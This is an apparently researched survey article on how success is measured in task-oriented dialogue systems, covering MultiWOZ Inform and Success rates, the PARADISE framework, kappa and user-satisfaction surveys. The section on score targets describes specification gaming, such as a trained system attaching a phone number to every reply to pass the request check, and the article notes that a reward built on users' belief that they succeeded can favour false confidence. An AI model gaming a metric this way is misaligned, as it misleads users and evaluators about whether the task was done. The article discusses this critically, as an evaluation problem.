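# Validity of task-success metrics in task-oriented dialogue systems

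## What success means in a task-oriented dialogue

A task-oriented dialogue system helps a person complete a specific task, such as finding a restaurant, booking a train or resolving a problem with an order, through spoken or written conversation. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes these systems from conversational agents, which chat on open topics without a particular task. A task-oriented system works in a restricted domain towards a goal that its testers can state in advance, and a short conversation counts in its favour. Most such systems query a database. The system determines what to search for from the user's words, asks for any missing details, reports what it finds and, if the domain allows it, makes a reservation.

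In the classic design, four components process each user message in sequence. The first extracts the facts from the message, and the second updates the dialogue state, a record of what the user has asked for so far. A dialogue manager then picks the next action, and a generator puts that action into words. Later designs replaced these components with a single trained neural network or a large language model. The basic test of success has stayed much the same because it is based on the conversation, not on how the system works internally.

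Testers give a goal to a paid participant or to a user simulator, a program that plays the user, and apply a scoring rule to the resulting conversation with the system. Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2023) reviewed 122 studies in *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* and found that researchers normally score success as yes or no. The success rate is then the share of conversations that score yes. According to *Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), the most common measures in earlier work are Inform and Success. Roughly, Inform counts the conversations in which the system offered something that fits the goal, and Success counts those in which it gave all the information the user wanted.

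### Writing the goal down

The terms used to describe goals come from the database. Each record, such as a hotel or restaurant, is an entity, and each attribute of an entity, such as its price range, area or phone number, is a slot. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski et al., 2018) divides slots by how the user uses them. Informable slots let the user narrow the search ("cheap", "in the centre"), and requestable slots are details the user may ask for, such as an address. In plainer terms, these are constraints and requests. The MultiWOZ dataset contains 10,438 written conversations in which one person plays a tourist and another plays a clerk with access to the database. It covers seven domains, including hotels, restaurants and trains. Some goals also include a booking, with slots for the day, the number of nights and the number of people.

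Take a traveller who wants a cheap hotel in the centre for two nights from Friday, and its phone number. Written as a user goal, her wish looks like this:

| Part of the goal | Slot | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | price range | cheap |
| Constraint | area | centre |
| Request | phone number | for the system to supply |
| Booking | first night | Friday |
| Booking | number of nights | 2 |

A person playing the traveller would normally see sentences instead of the table. In *RiSAWOZ* (2020), a Chinese dataset, the goal is a short text that only the user can see, and the user works through it step by step with the system. MultiWOZ revealed its goals gradually to avoid overloading the user. It also deliberately included some constraints that no entity in the database matched, and gave the user a fallback, such as trying British food if no restaurant serves Australasian.

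However, the people in these tests don't want a hotel; they are given randomly generated goals. For *JMultiWOZ*, a Japanese counterpart of MultiWOZ, Ohashi, Hirai and colleagues (2024) generated 5,000 distinct goals by picking one to three domains for each goal and two to seven slots for each domain. They hired people to pursue these goals and collected 4,508 conversations. They kept 4,246 after removing those with major errors, such as a worker misreading the goal, and those in which the final database search did not match the goal's constraints. This filtering is sensible for a training set, but it makes the written goal the standard of correctness. A conversation that strays from the goal counts as noise even if the two people understood each other perfectly well.

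### A conversation that passes and fails

A simple scoring rule for the hotel goal would return 1 if the hotel is cheap and central, the system has stated the hotel's phone number, and the booking is for two nights from Friday. Otherwise it would return 0.

Now suppose the traveller's train arrives at 11:40 p.m. She asks for a cheap hotel in the centre, and accepts one that the database lists as cheap and central. The system books two nights from Friday and gives her a reference number and, when she asks, the hotel's phone number. She rates the conversation five out of five. Every row of the table is satisfied, so the rule returns 1. But the hotel's reception closes at 10 p.m., so when she arrives on Friday night, the door is locked and nobody answers the phone.

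A success rate tends to conflate four things that differed in this case: what the person needs, the goal as written down, the outcome in the world, and what the person believes and feels afterwards. She needed a bed on Friday night at a price she could pay. The written goal had five slots, but none for an arrival time. MultiWOZ's slots would not have allowed one, since they include arrival and departure times only for trains and taxis, though JMultiWOZ does list a check-in time for accommodation. The outcome was a genuine reservation that she could not use. When the chat ended, she believed everything had gone well, and a rating taken then would have recorded her as satisfied.

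Small changes to the story make the four disagree in other ways. If the reservation request fails silently and the system still announces a booking, she leaves just as happy but has no room. A rule based only on the transcript would score that conversation 1, while a rule that checks the database would score it 0. If the booking goes through correctly after fifteen turns of misunderstanding and she resolves never to use the service again, the conversation still scores 1. The score can also be too low. Suppose no cheap hotel in the centre has a room, and the system tells her so and suggests one a short bus ride away, which suits her fine. That conversation scores 0 unless the goal's author has written in a fallback.

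The gap between facts and impressions also appears outside hotels. Braggaar and colleagues cite a study of patients by Thompson and colleagues (1996) in which perceived waiting time predicted satisfaction better than actual waiting time. They expect something similar when a chatbot transfers a customer to a queue for a human.

### Recorded conversations and live ones

Much published scoring involves no live conversation. Researchers take a stored conversation between two people, show the system the history up to a given turn, collect its next reply, and move on to the next turn. The procedure takes few resources and anyone can repeat it. *How to Evaluate Your Dialogue Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the drawback. At every turn the system receives the recorded history, with the human clerk's replies in place of its own, so an early mistake does not affect later turns. If the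 system reads "centre" as "north" in its first reply, the traveller does not object, because her recorded turns respond to a clerk who found her a central hotel.

In a live test, the system's own replies become part of the dialogue history, so a wrong area in the first turn leads to a wrong hotel, a correction, or a user who gives up. Simulators are popular because hiring people for these tests is expensive. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (2020) lists their advantages: they can hold multi-turn conversations with a complete system, and they produce conversations that no dataset contains.

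Deriu and colleagues call the agenda-based simulator the most popular design. It draws a random goal, hidden from the system under test, and turns it into a stack of things to say. For the hotel goal, the stack would hold the price, the area, the request for a phone number and the booking details. The simulator revises the stack after each system reply. If the system has misunderstood the area, for example, the simulator puts a denial on top. The method works well enough for training. A system trained against such a simulator had an average success rate of 90.6% in 160 conversations with people.

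The simulator contains the written goal and the rules for pursuing it, but it has no real need to travel and no opinion of the service. A simulated test can therefore compare the outcome with the written goal, but it can't measure whether the system met a person's need or how that person felt about it. The simulator also talks differently from people. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) describes a test of three systems on paid participants, who wrote much shorter requests than the simulator did and seemed intent on finishing the assigned goal quickly. Some of that haste may come from the payment, so paid participants are also an uncertain guide to how travellers spending their own money would behave.

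### Who gives the rating

In the same 2025 study, participants answered two questions after each conversation. They said whether the system had provided all the information, yes or no, and rated how they felt on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. One of the systems, EmoLoop, scored 0.826 on the yes-or-no question and 3.86 on the scale. The first figure is perceived success and the second is closer to satisfaction, and neither comes from checking the hotel against the goal. Li and colleagues describe a similar division in PyDial, a toolkit for building dialogue systems. One of its evaluators compares the constraints and requests that the system identified with the true values, and another asks the user how the conversation went. Li and colleagues also cite experiments by Shi and colleagues in which automatically computed success did not necessarily correlate with users'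 own reports of whether the system had solved their problem.

Users in tests are fallible judges of success, for several reasons collected by Deriu and colleagues. People interpret the same questionnaire item differently. In the laboratory, they forget parts of their assigned goal and so misjudge whether they achieved it. For example, a participant who has forgotten that the goal included getting a phone number will report success without one. Outside the laboratory, where feedback is optional, the ratings probably over-represent conversations that went well.

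For these reasons, and because it is convenient, many researchers ask someone other than the user to judge success. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) already noted a move from ratings by people who had used the system to ratings by third parties who read or hear the recorded dialogue. In *Frames* (2017), a set of travel-booking conversations between people, the user rated how cooperative the person playing the system had been, from 1 to 5. The person playing the system then saw the user's written task and judged whether the user had accomplished it. The two judgments measure different things and come from people with different knowledge, so an average of them would mean very little.

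Deriu and colleagues' survey concludes that expert ratings can replace users' ratings. Its best figures on this come from Schmitt and Ultes (2015), who studied a telephone service for bus times in Pittsburgh. Users in a laboratory rated the conversation after every turn, and experts later rated the same conversations. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. On 200 calls from real passengers, for which there were no such user ratings, the experts' agreement with one another reached 0.72. The survey's conclusion seems fair for comparing systems across many conversations, but with a correlation of 0.66, an expert could easily rate a single conversation well when the user was dissatisfied. Even an expert could not tell from the hotel transcript that the traveller would arrive after ten.

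### Terms from measurement theory

In the social sciences, a construct is an idea, such as intelligence or socio-economic status, that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from things they can. An operationalisation is the definition that makes the construct measurable. In the hotel case, the construct might be "the conversation got the traveller what she needed", and the checks are one operationalisation of it. There are many others. The measures of success that Braggaar and colleagues found include match rates, surveys, system logs, counts of how often users had to repeat a task, and the number of turns. A low number of turns is good for a quick enquiry, while a high number is good for a chatbot meant to keep people company.

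Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, warn against treating a construct as identical to its operationalisation, because this makes any mismatch between them hard to see. One of their examples is the use of models in American health care to choose patients for extra support. The models were meant to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but many used the cost of care instead. Black patients had incurred much lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, and only 18% of the patients selected by one model were Black.

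Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. A rule that scores the hotel transcript 1 every time is perfectly reliable, even though the traveller could not get into the hotel. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically covering too little of what it is supposed to measure. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) argues that when a measure fails for lack of reliability, the idea behind it may be sound and only the execution needs work. A rule that omits arrival times, however, needs a different goal, and running it more carefully will not help.

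Validity concerns whether the score measures the right thing, and it comes in several forms:

- Content validity is the degree to which the measure covers the whole of the construct. The hotel rule covers price, area, dates and phone number, and leaves out whether the traveller can get in.
- Criterion validity is the degree to which the score agrees with some outside standard. The testers might ring a hundred travellers a week later, ask whether they slept at the hotel, and compare the answers with the 1s and 0s. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) separates concurrent comparisons from predictive ones, which test whether a score foretells performance in real use.
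- Construct validity is the degree to which the score measures the thing it is said to measure. Part of the evidence is that it rises and falls with related measures, such as travellers' own reports that they got what they wanted, and does not rise merely because the system is wordy.

Jacobs and Wallach note that some disciplines treat content and criterion validity as separate from construct validity, while others group them under it. They use the broader definition of construct validity, as does *Measurement Without Validity*. This definition suits dialogue metrics well because an undisputed outside standard is rarely available and the case for a metric has to rest on several kinds of evidence. Jacobs and Wallach also insist that validity is a matter of degree.

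*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in holding that researchers validate the inference they draw from a score, rather than the metric itself. From a score of 1 in the hotel conversation, we can safely infer that the system can find a matching record and copy a date correctly. We would need much more evidence to infer that it serves travellers well, yet the same score is often used to support both inferences.

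### When the score becomes the target

Developers use rules like the hotel rule to measure systems, and they also train systems to score well on them. Li and colleagues report that reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn a numerical reward, is used in dialogue systems mainly to raise the success rate and reduce the number of turns. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. When clerks were simply doing their jobs, a phone number in the transcript was a decent sign that someone had asked for it and received an answer, but it is a much weaker sign if a system's reward depends on the number being there.

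The result is often specification gaming, in which the system meets the literal scoring rule without achieving the rule's purpose. A system that attaches a phone number to every reply, whether or not the traveller has settled on a hotel, will pass the request part of the test every time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the same weakness in experiments on AI tools, where researchers may choose outcomes that are easy to score and that a model can improve without any real gain in human skill.

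Gaming a metric is sometimes hard to distinguish from good design. *Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* describes a system that shows the user a table of every matching entity, with all the information the database holds on each. The paper notes that measuring Inform then amounts to measuring Success, because the table already contains whatever the user might ask for. Many travellers would like such a table, but with it the request part of the score can no longer distinguish a system that understood a question about a phone number from one that did not.

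## PARADISE: predicting user satisfaction from task success and dialogue costs

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) at AT&T based *PARADISE* ("PARAdigm for DIalogue System Evaluation") on criterion validity. They used user satisfaction as the outside criterion and treated task success as one of several possible predictors. Most task-oriented systems at the time worked by telephone and often misheard their callers.

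Walker and colleagues started from Danieli and Gerbino's (1995) comparison of two train-timetable systems. One system confirmed each detail with a yes-or-no question before moving on. The other included its guess in its next question, and the caller had to object if the guess was wrong. The first system completed more transactions, but its conversations were about twice as long, and Danieli and Gerbino had no way to tell which difference mattered more. Walker and colleagues proposed using users' ratings to decide this.

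### The task as a set of values

An attribute-value matrix lists each piece of information that the caller and the system must exchange, and its possible values. It closely resembles the table of slots for the hotel goal. The timetable task has four attributes: departure city, arrival city, part of the day (morning or evening) and departure time. The caller supplies the first three and the system supplies the time. Each test scenario has a key, such as Torino, Milano, evening, 8 p.m., and the testers compare the final values from the conversation against it, ignoring how the conversation reached them. In the paper's sample dialogues, the more cautious system takes 23 utterances and the other takes 10, but both end with the same four values and so count as equally successful.

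Walker and colleagues add a fifth attribute, request type, to cover reservations, with the values "reserve" and "purchase". This attribute records that the system understood what the caller wanted done, but not whether anyone reserved the seat, so a dialogue in which the booking failed silently would still match the key.

The testers then pool the conversations in a confusion matrix, a grid with the correct values along the top and the values conveyed down the side. Each match adds one to a cell on the diagonal, and each misunderstanding left uncorrected at the end of a conversation adds one to a cell off the diagonal. If the system recognizes "Torino" as "Trento" and the caller corrects it, the final value is right and the matrix shows no error. The effort of correcting it counts as a dialogue cost.

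### Kappa, or agreement beyond chance

The success measure is kappa (κ), a statistic that researchers already used to measure how far two people agree when they label the same material. Here the conversations take the place of one person and the answer key the place of the other:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of values that agree with the key, and P(E) is the share that would agree by chance. Suppose a hotel system identifies the right area in 80% of conversations, and there are four equally common areas, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Then κ = (0.80 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.55 / 0.75, or about 0.73, which means the system achieves 73% of the possible improvement over guessing. With two areas, guessing would be right half the time, and the same 80% would give 0.60. Without the correction for chance, a system that chooses between morning and evening would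 score the same as one that chooses among hundreds of stations, if both were right equally often. Walker and colleagues argue that kappa therefore allows comparisons between systems with different tasks.

In the paper's own example, kappa depends heavily on the estimate of chance agreement, P(E). The example uses 100 invented conversations with each of two timetable systems, or 400 values per system. Squaring each value's share of all the entries in the key and adding the squares gives a P(E) of 0.079. The cautious system conveyed 79.5% of the values correctly, for a kappa of 0.777, and the brisk one 59%, for a kappa of 0.555. P(E) is so low because all four attributes share one matrix, which treats "Milano" as a possible guess for the part of the day. A footnote in the paper warns that this inflates kappa and suggests averaging separate kappas for each attribute instead. On the same data,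 averaging gives about 0.70 for the cautious system and 0.41 for the brisk one.

Testers can also compute kappa for a single conversation, using the fraction of its values that match. With P(E) at 0.079, a caller who gets two of the four values right scores 0.46, and one who gets three right scores 0.73. This is more informative than a plain 0 or 1, but also more forgiving. A caller who scores 0.73 would still miss her train if the one wrong value were the departure time. Walker and colleagues note another limitation, which is that kappa gives no extra credit for a better solution, such as an express train instead of a local one, or for useful information that the caller didn't ask for.

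Walker, Litman and colleagues note in *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE* (1998) that measures of task success are objective only when the user's task is well defined, as in a controlled experiment. With real callers, there is usually no answer key, so someone has to judge whether they got what they wanted.

### Costs, weights and an awkward ranking

Costs are anything in the conversation that a designer would want less of: turns, elapsed time, inappropriate replies, or repair utterances, in which the caller and the system sort out a misunderstanding. The full model is:

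Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Each cᵢ is a cost, wᵢ is its weight, and α is the weight on kappa. N converts each measure to a Z score, the number of standard deviations it lies from the average. This puts seconds, utterances and kappa on one scale, so their weights can be compared. In the example, conversations average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, so a conversation of 23 utterances has a Z score of −0.83.

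To set the weights, the testers survey users after each conversation and run a multiple linear regression to find the weights that best predict their satisfaction ratings. Walker and colleagues demonstrated this on 16 invented callers, eight for each system, with ratings from 1 to 6. The regression gave kappa a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances a weight of 0.78, and together they accounted for 92% of the variance in satisfaction. The total number of utterances dropped out of the model, in part because it nearly duplicated the number of repairs (correlation 0.91).

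With these weights, the brisk system has the higher average performance, 0.44 against −0.44, although the difference is not statistically significant. Yet four of its eight callers ended up with wrong information, compared with two of the cautious system's eight. The data are invented, so they are not evidence about real callers. But the example shows that when user satisfaction is the criterion, a system that fails more often can score higher if users resent repairs more than failure, or don't notice the failure.

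Once a team has fitted the weights, it can predict satisfaction from the logs instead of running surveys. Walker and colleagues caution that researchers should refit the function over many tasks and strategies to see which predictors remain predictive.

### The email agent

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker applied the method to ELVIS, a system that let people access their email by phone. In the training phase, 73 people made three calls each, 219 in all, to complete small tasks such as finding the time and place of a meeting in a message from Kim. ELVIS randomly varied how it ran the calls. In some it led by asking for one item at a time, and in others it waited for callers to say what they wanted. It also varied how it summarised the inbox and presented several matching messages.

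After each call the users filled in a web form. Its questions included whether ELVIS was easy to understand, whether it understood them, whether the message was easy to find, whether the pace was right and whether they would use ELVIS regularly. Walker converted each answer to a number from 1 to 5 and added the numbers up, for a satisfaction score with a stated range of 8 to 40. (The paper lists nine questions, which would give 9 to 45, so one of them probably didn't count.)

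The form also supplied two measures of success. Users answered yes or no to whether they had completed the task, and wrote down what they had found out, such as Lee's phone number. Walker could have compared those details with an answer key and computed kappa. She used the yes-or-no answer instead because some earlier results had indicated that users' perception of success predicted their overall satisfaction better.

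Callers' own reports of whether they completed the task are a sensible choice for predicting satisfaction. They are a much weaker measure of whether the task got done, because a caller who wrote down the wrong number and believed it was right would count as a success. They may also predict satisfaction partly because the same person answers both sets of questions on the same page within minutes of the call, and a good or bad mood will affect all the answers. The sections on GAUGE and on other satisfaction studies discuss how often callers are wrong about whether they succeeded.

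The regression on the training calls kept four predictors:

Performance = 0.27·Comp + 0.54·MRS − 0.09·BargeIn% + 0.15·Rejection%

Comp is perceived completion. MRS, the mean recognition score, measures how much of the callers' meaning the system captured. BargeIn% is the rate at which callers interrupted, and Rejection% is the rate at which ELVIS replied that it hadn't understood. Together, the four accounted for 39% of the variance in satisfaction, and for 38% on average in calls held out of the fitting. MRS has twice the weight of Comp. The positive weight on rejections looks odd, since callers probably don't like being told that the system hasn't understood them. Walker also used rejections to compute the recognition score, so the regression may have split one effect between two terms.

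Walker then used this function as the reward in reinforcement learning. Each training call received one performance value, credited to its final state, and the algorithm worked backwards to estimate which earlier choices had led to better results. In the learned policy, ELVIS leads the conversation and reads out the first matching message straight away. When six new users made 18 calls to this version, average satisfaction was 31.7, up from 27.5 in training, a statistically significant rise (p = 0.047). Perceived completion rose from 85% to 94%. Calls lengthened from 312 to 369 seconds, and recognition barely changed.

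Eighteen calls from six people are a small test. Part of the gain also comes from dropping the calls in which ELVIS waited for the caller, because the training calls in which it led already averaged 28.9. Still, this was an early case of a system trained on a reward fitted to the ratings of real users. Walker chose this reward because callers could finish the errands with any version of ELVIS, so a reward for completion alone would have shown no difference between the strategies. She also argues against using satisfaction alone, because a system isn't successful unless it helps the user complete a task.

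The fitted function only partly resolves her own objection to satisfaction. The satisfaction ratings determine how much weight completion gets, and completion is measured by whether the caller believes the task was completed. A change that made callers more confident without making them right more often would therefore raise the reward. The same risk applies to later work on training for success.

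### Objections to the survey and the sum

All the weights depend on the satisfaction survey, which has weak foundations. In *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006), Hajdinjak and Mihelič report Hone and Graham's (2000) argument that the choice of questions was based on neither theory nor sound empirical work. Hone and Graham also argued that the answers should be summed only if all the questions measure the same construct. If a caller finds the synthetic voice clear but the system very slow, the total describes neither opinion.

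Usability research supports the same conclusion. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) cites a meta-analysis by Hornbæk and Law that found average correlations of only about 0.2 among effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, and equally weak ones among the specific measures, including task completion and user satisfaction. A correlation of 0.2 means one measure accounts for about 4% of the variance in the other. Hornbæk and Law concluded that the associations were too weak to justify a single summary score. Sauro and Kindlund had earlier reported higher correlations, which Hornbæk and Law thought might be due to small samples and simple task-level measures.

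PARADISE estimates how closely task success and user satisfaction are correlated rather than assuming that they are, so a low correlation would show up as a small weight on success. This is a partial defense of PARADISE, but it doesn't justify using the survey total to measure satisfaction. Hajdinjak and Mihelič suggest summing only the answers that bear on the part of the system under study. When they did this for the dialogue manager, using four of the eight questions in their version of the survey, the share of variance explained rose from 26% to 46% in one experiment but only from 58% to 59% in the other.

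The survey also overlaps with the predictors, since one question is whether the system understood the caller and the recognition score measures how well it did. Recognition may therefore have a large weight in the email study partly because the satisfaction score includes that question.

The model's additive form is also open to challenge, because each repair lowers predicted performance by the same amount whether or not the caller ends up with the right train. One of the 16 invented callers obtained all four values after 36 repair utterances, and another got three of the four wrong after 18. Under the fitted weights, predicted performance is about −0.82 for the first caller and about −0.61 for the second, yet the first has the higher satisfaction rating, 2 compared with 1. Walker and colleagues chose a sum because success and the costs appeared to contribute independently. They accepted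 that future data might show otherwise and that the model might then need interaction terms, which would let the effect of a repair depend on the outcome.

Hajdinjak and Mihelič also warn that if two predictors in the regression correlate above 0.7, small errors in the data can change the weights greatly. Such pairs are not always obvious; in their data, the number of help messages was highly correlated with the number of missing responses. They note that earlier PARADISE studies did not report normalising the satisfaction ratings along with the predictors. They recommend normalising the ratings and converting the predictions back to the original scale, because the predictions are usually less accurate otherwise.

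### Whether the weights carry over

A function fitted to one system is most useful if it also predicts satisfaction with the next one. Hajdinjak and Mihelič tested a telephone weather service in two Wizard-of-Oz experiments, in which a hidden person does part of the system's work. In both, the hidden person handled speech understanding. In the first, with 76 users, that person also decided what the system should do next. In the second, with 68 users, a new dialogue manager made those decisions. The table compares the two resulting functions for overall satisfaction with those from the earlier papers.

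| Data | Weight on task success | Other weights | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented train callers (Walker and colleagues) | 0.40 (kappa) | repair utterances −0.78 | 92% |
| Email by phone (Walker) | 0.27 (perceived completion) | recognition 0.54, interruptions −0.09, rejections 0.15 | 39% |
| Weather, person in charge (Hajdinjak and Mihelič) | none | "no data" replies −0.69, replies steering the user to available data −0.16 | 58% |
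| Weather, program in charge (Hajdinjak and Mihelič) | 0.18 (kappa) | share of checking moves −0.30, elapsed time −0.23 | 26% |

The two weather functions have no predictor in common. Both also appear to fit better than they did on the full data. Before Hajdinjak and Mihelič removed about 10% of the observations as outliers, the functions explained 44% and 18% of the variance.

Hajdinjak and Mihelič's preferred explanation for the mismatch is that the two versions managed the conversation differently, so different things annoyed their users. If so, the old weights may no longer apply once a system is revised, which is a problem for anyone who wants to fit them once and then skip the surveys. However, Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000) tested fitted models on other systems, experimental conditions and user populations. They found that the models generalised well across two systems, and called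 them a first approximation to a general model.

Speech recognition might reconcile these results. Hajdinjak and Mihelič note that recognition is repeatedly the outstanding predictor of satisfaction in PARADISE studies, and claim that it masks the significance of other predictors. If callers to two systems suffer mainly from being misheard, a function fitted to one will probably work on the other. That shared source of annoyance disappears when a person interprets what callers say. Kappa also rose to averages of 0.94 and 0.98 in the weather experiments, and when nearly every conversation gets the same score, that score can't explain why some users were happier than others, however much success matters to them.

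### Calls to a library

The same ceiling affects a study of dialogue between humans. Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues (2011), in *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, applied the method to telephone calls between librarians and patrons of a braille and talking-book library in New York. They expected that success and costs alone would predict satisfaction poorly when both parties were human. For 76 calls with book requests, they computed task success as the share of requested or proposed books that the librarian identified, whether or not the library had them available.

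More than 90% of requests succeeded, and every request succeeded in 78% of the calls. Two annotators listened to the recordings, read the transcripts and rated how satisfied each patron seemed; the patrons themselves did not fill in a survey. The ratings ranged only from 3.8 to 4.7 out of 5. With so little variation in either success or satisfaction, even a strong link between them would be hard to detect.

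The success percentage was among the most significant predictors in the 50 training calls but not in the 26 test calls, and the costs were even less reliable. The features that mattered in the test calls were the number of non-specific requests (such as for any book by a certain author) and how often the two people talked over each other, particularly outside the book requests. Passonneau and colleagues speculate that overlapping speech in the more sociable parts of a call is a sign of rapport. Patrons may well enjoy talking through what they might like to read, even though PARADISE counts the time this takes as a cost.

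These alternative predictors should be interpreted as cautiously as the weak result for success. The researchers started with 50 candidate features for 50 training calls and kept 15. Those 15 accounted for 79% of the variance on the test calls, but their weights were very different from those in training. With 26 calls, 15 random predictors would account for about 60% of the variance on average.

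The call with the lowest success rate in the collection, 62.5%, had a long mixture of specific and open-ended requests and a lot of overlapping talk. The annotators still gave it 4.7, the top of the range.

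## MultiWOZ: Inform and Success rates computed from recorded conversations

PARADISE requires people to use a system and then rate it. Since 2018, many researchers have instead scored their systems on MultiWOZ, which requires no live users or ratings. A script checks the system's replies to recorded user messages and computes two percentages, the Inform rate and the Success rate. Budzianowski and colleagues reported both when they released the dataset. They warned that evaluation without direct interaction with real users can be misleading, and presented several automatic metrics together to make the results easier to interpret.

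### The recorded conversations

Of the 10,438 conversations, 3,406 cover one domain and 7,032 cover two to five, as when a tourist wants a hotel, a restaurant nearby and a taxi between them. Single-domain conversations average about 9 turns and multi-domain conversations about 15. In all, 1,249 online workers took part. Several might contribute to the same conversation, each reading the history before adding a message. Budzianowski and colleagues found that only a small share of the resulting conversations were incoherent.

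The worker playing the clerk typed the tourist's wishes into a web form that searched the database. The form kept its contents from turn to turn, and these became the dataset's labels for the dialogue state. Systems trained on MultiWOZ learn to reproduce these labels.

Budzianowski and colleagues set aside about 1,000 conversations each for testing and tuning. To make the comparison between systems fair, they excluded conversations that left the assigned task unfinished from both sets. A human clerk therefore completed the task successfully in every test conversation, so the rates don't measure how a system performs when a tourist gives up halfway.

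### From replies to percentages

The scoring relies on delexicalisation, which replaces specific values in a reply with placeholders. For example, "The Rose Hotel's number is 555 0134" becomes "HOTEL-NAME's number is HOTEL-PHONE". A system trained on such text learns how to phrase an answer without memorising values such as phone numbers, and a separate program can fill them in later. *Variational Latent-State GPT for Semi-Supervised Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical sequence. For each user message, the system writes out the dialogue state, uses it to look up the database, chooses an action and produces a delexicalised reply.

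The two rates then take five steps to compute:

1. The researchers feed the system the user's messages from a test conversation one at a time, and save the state and the reply that it produces for each.
2. The script searches each reply for a placeholder that identifies an entity, such as a hotel name or a train number. When it finds one, it queries the database with the state that the system had tracked at that point and records the result as the system's offer in that domain. A later offer in the same domain replaces an earlier one.
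3. At the end of the conversation, the script queries the database with the constraints in the written goal and compares the result with the last offer. The conversation passes Inform if the offer fits in every domain that the comparison covers.
4. The script then checks whether a placeholder for each requested slot appeared in the system's replies. A conversation that passed Inform and has all of these placeholders passes Success.
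5. Each rate is the percentage of test conversations that pass.

Success cannot exceed Inform, and the gap between them is the share of conversations in which the system offered something suitable but left out a requested detail. Budzianowski and colleagues' best baseline scored 71.33% on Inform and 60.96% on Success, so about one conversation in ten failed only because a requested detail was missing.

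Conversations that cover several domains are harder to pass. If a system makes a suitable offer 90% of the time in each domain, and its errors are independent, it will pass 73% of conversations that cover three domains. This helps explain why the same kind of network scored 99.58% on Inform when Budzianowski and colleagues trained and tested it on Cam676, a smaller set of conversations about restaurants.

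In both tests, the network received the correct dialogue state from the clerk's form, so errors in tracking the tourist's requests could not have caused failures. Even with a correct state, a conversation can still fail Inform if the system never mentions an entity in one of the domains, or if its last mention of one comes before the tourist has stated all the constraints. The 71.33% therefore mostly measures what the network mentioned and when.

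### One conversation scored by hand

The traveller from the first section wants a cheap hotel in the centre for two nights from Friday, and its phone number. MultiWOZ goals with a booking typically also tell the user to get the reference number, so the traveller has two requests. Suppose the database lists ten cheap hotels, three of them in the centre.

Her first recorded message asks for a cheap hotel in the centre. The system tracks both values and replies that HOTEL-NAME is cheap and central. The script finds the name placeholder, queries the database for cheap hotels in the centre and records the three matches as the offer. Her second message asks for two nights from Friday and the phone number. The system replies that the booking is complete, the reference number is HOTEL-REFERENCE and the phone number is HOTEL-PHONE. This reply names no hotel, so the script keeps the earlier offer,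 and it marks both requests as answered. A query with the goal's own constraints returns the same three hotels, so the conversation scores 1 on both Inform and Success.

Small changes to the system's behaviour give these scores:

| What the system does | Inform | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a fitting hotel, then gives the phone and reference numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Does the same but leaves out the phone number | 1 | 0 |
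| Tracks "north" instead of "centre" | 0 | 0 |
| Offers a fitting hotel but books three nights from Thursday | 1 | 1 |

If these four conversations made up the whole test set, the Inform rate would be 75% and the Success rate 50%. The last conversation passes because the script compares the hotel with the goal and looks for a reference number placeholder, but does not compare the dates. The two booking rows of her written goal therefore affect the score only through that placeholder.

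### Values behind the placeholders

The placeholder HOTEL-PHONE gets the same credit whatever phone number replaces it. If the program that fills in the values reads from the wrong database row, every traveller gets a wrong number, but the Inform and Success rates don't change. PARADISE is stricter here because its answer key contains actual values.

The script also never determines which hotel the traveller was offered. A real system would have to name one of the three hotels, but the script works with the list that the database returned.

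This was a reasonable simplification for the systems of 2018. A program that copies a phone number from a database will rarely get it wrong, and the difficult part was learning when to give it. The simplification is less reasonable for a large language model that writes complete sentences, because it can invent a plausible number. To score its replies by the same rule, researchers have to replace the values in the text with placeholders. If they recognise phone numbers by their format, an invented number will become HOTEL-PHONE, just as a correct one would.

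### Users who cannot react

*Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li et al., 2022) calls the main problem with recorded user messages "policy mismatch." In one example, the user wants an Indian restaurant, the recorded clerk asks about the price range, and the user answers that expensive would be great. A system under test might just as sensibly ask which part of town the user prefers, but the next recorded message would still be about price. In another example, the system asks where a taxi should pick the user up, and the user replies with an arrival time.

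Cheng and colleagues measured how often this happens by training a classifier to judge whether neighbouring messages belong together. It gave the human conversations in the test set an average coherence score of 93.1%. When a system's replies replaced the clerk's, the score fell to about 83%.

Researchers also differ in what they show the system at each turn. Some supply the clerk's earlier replies as the history. According to Liu and colleagues, UBAR, a system built on the language model GPT-2, uses its own earlier replies instead. Its early mistakes can therefore affect its later replies, but the user's messages stay fixed in both setups.

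The mismatch can lower or raise a system's score. It can penalise a system that asks a good question and gets an irrelevant answer. It can also inflate the score of a weak system, because the recorded tourist eventually states every constraint in the goal in response to a competent clerk's questions. A system that never asks about price will therefore still learn that the hotel should be cheap. With a live user who waits for questions, the same system might search on half the constraints.

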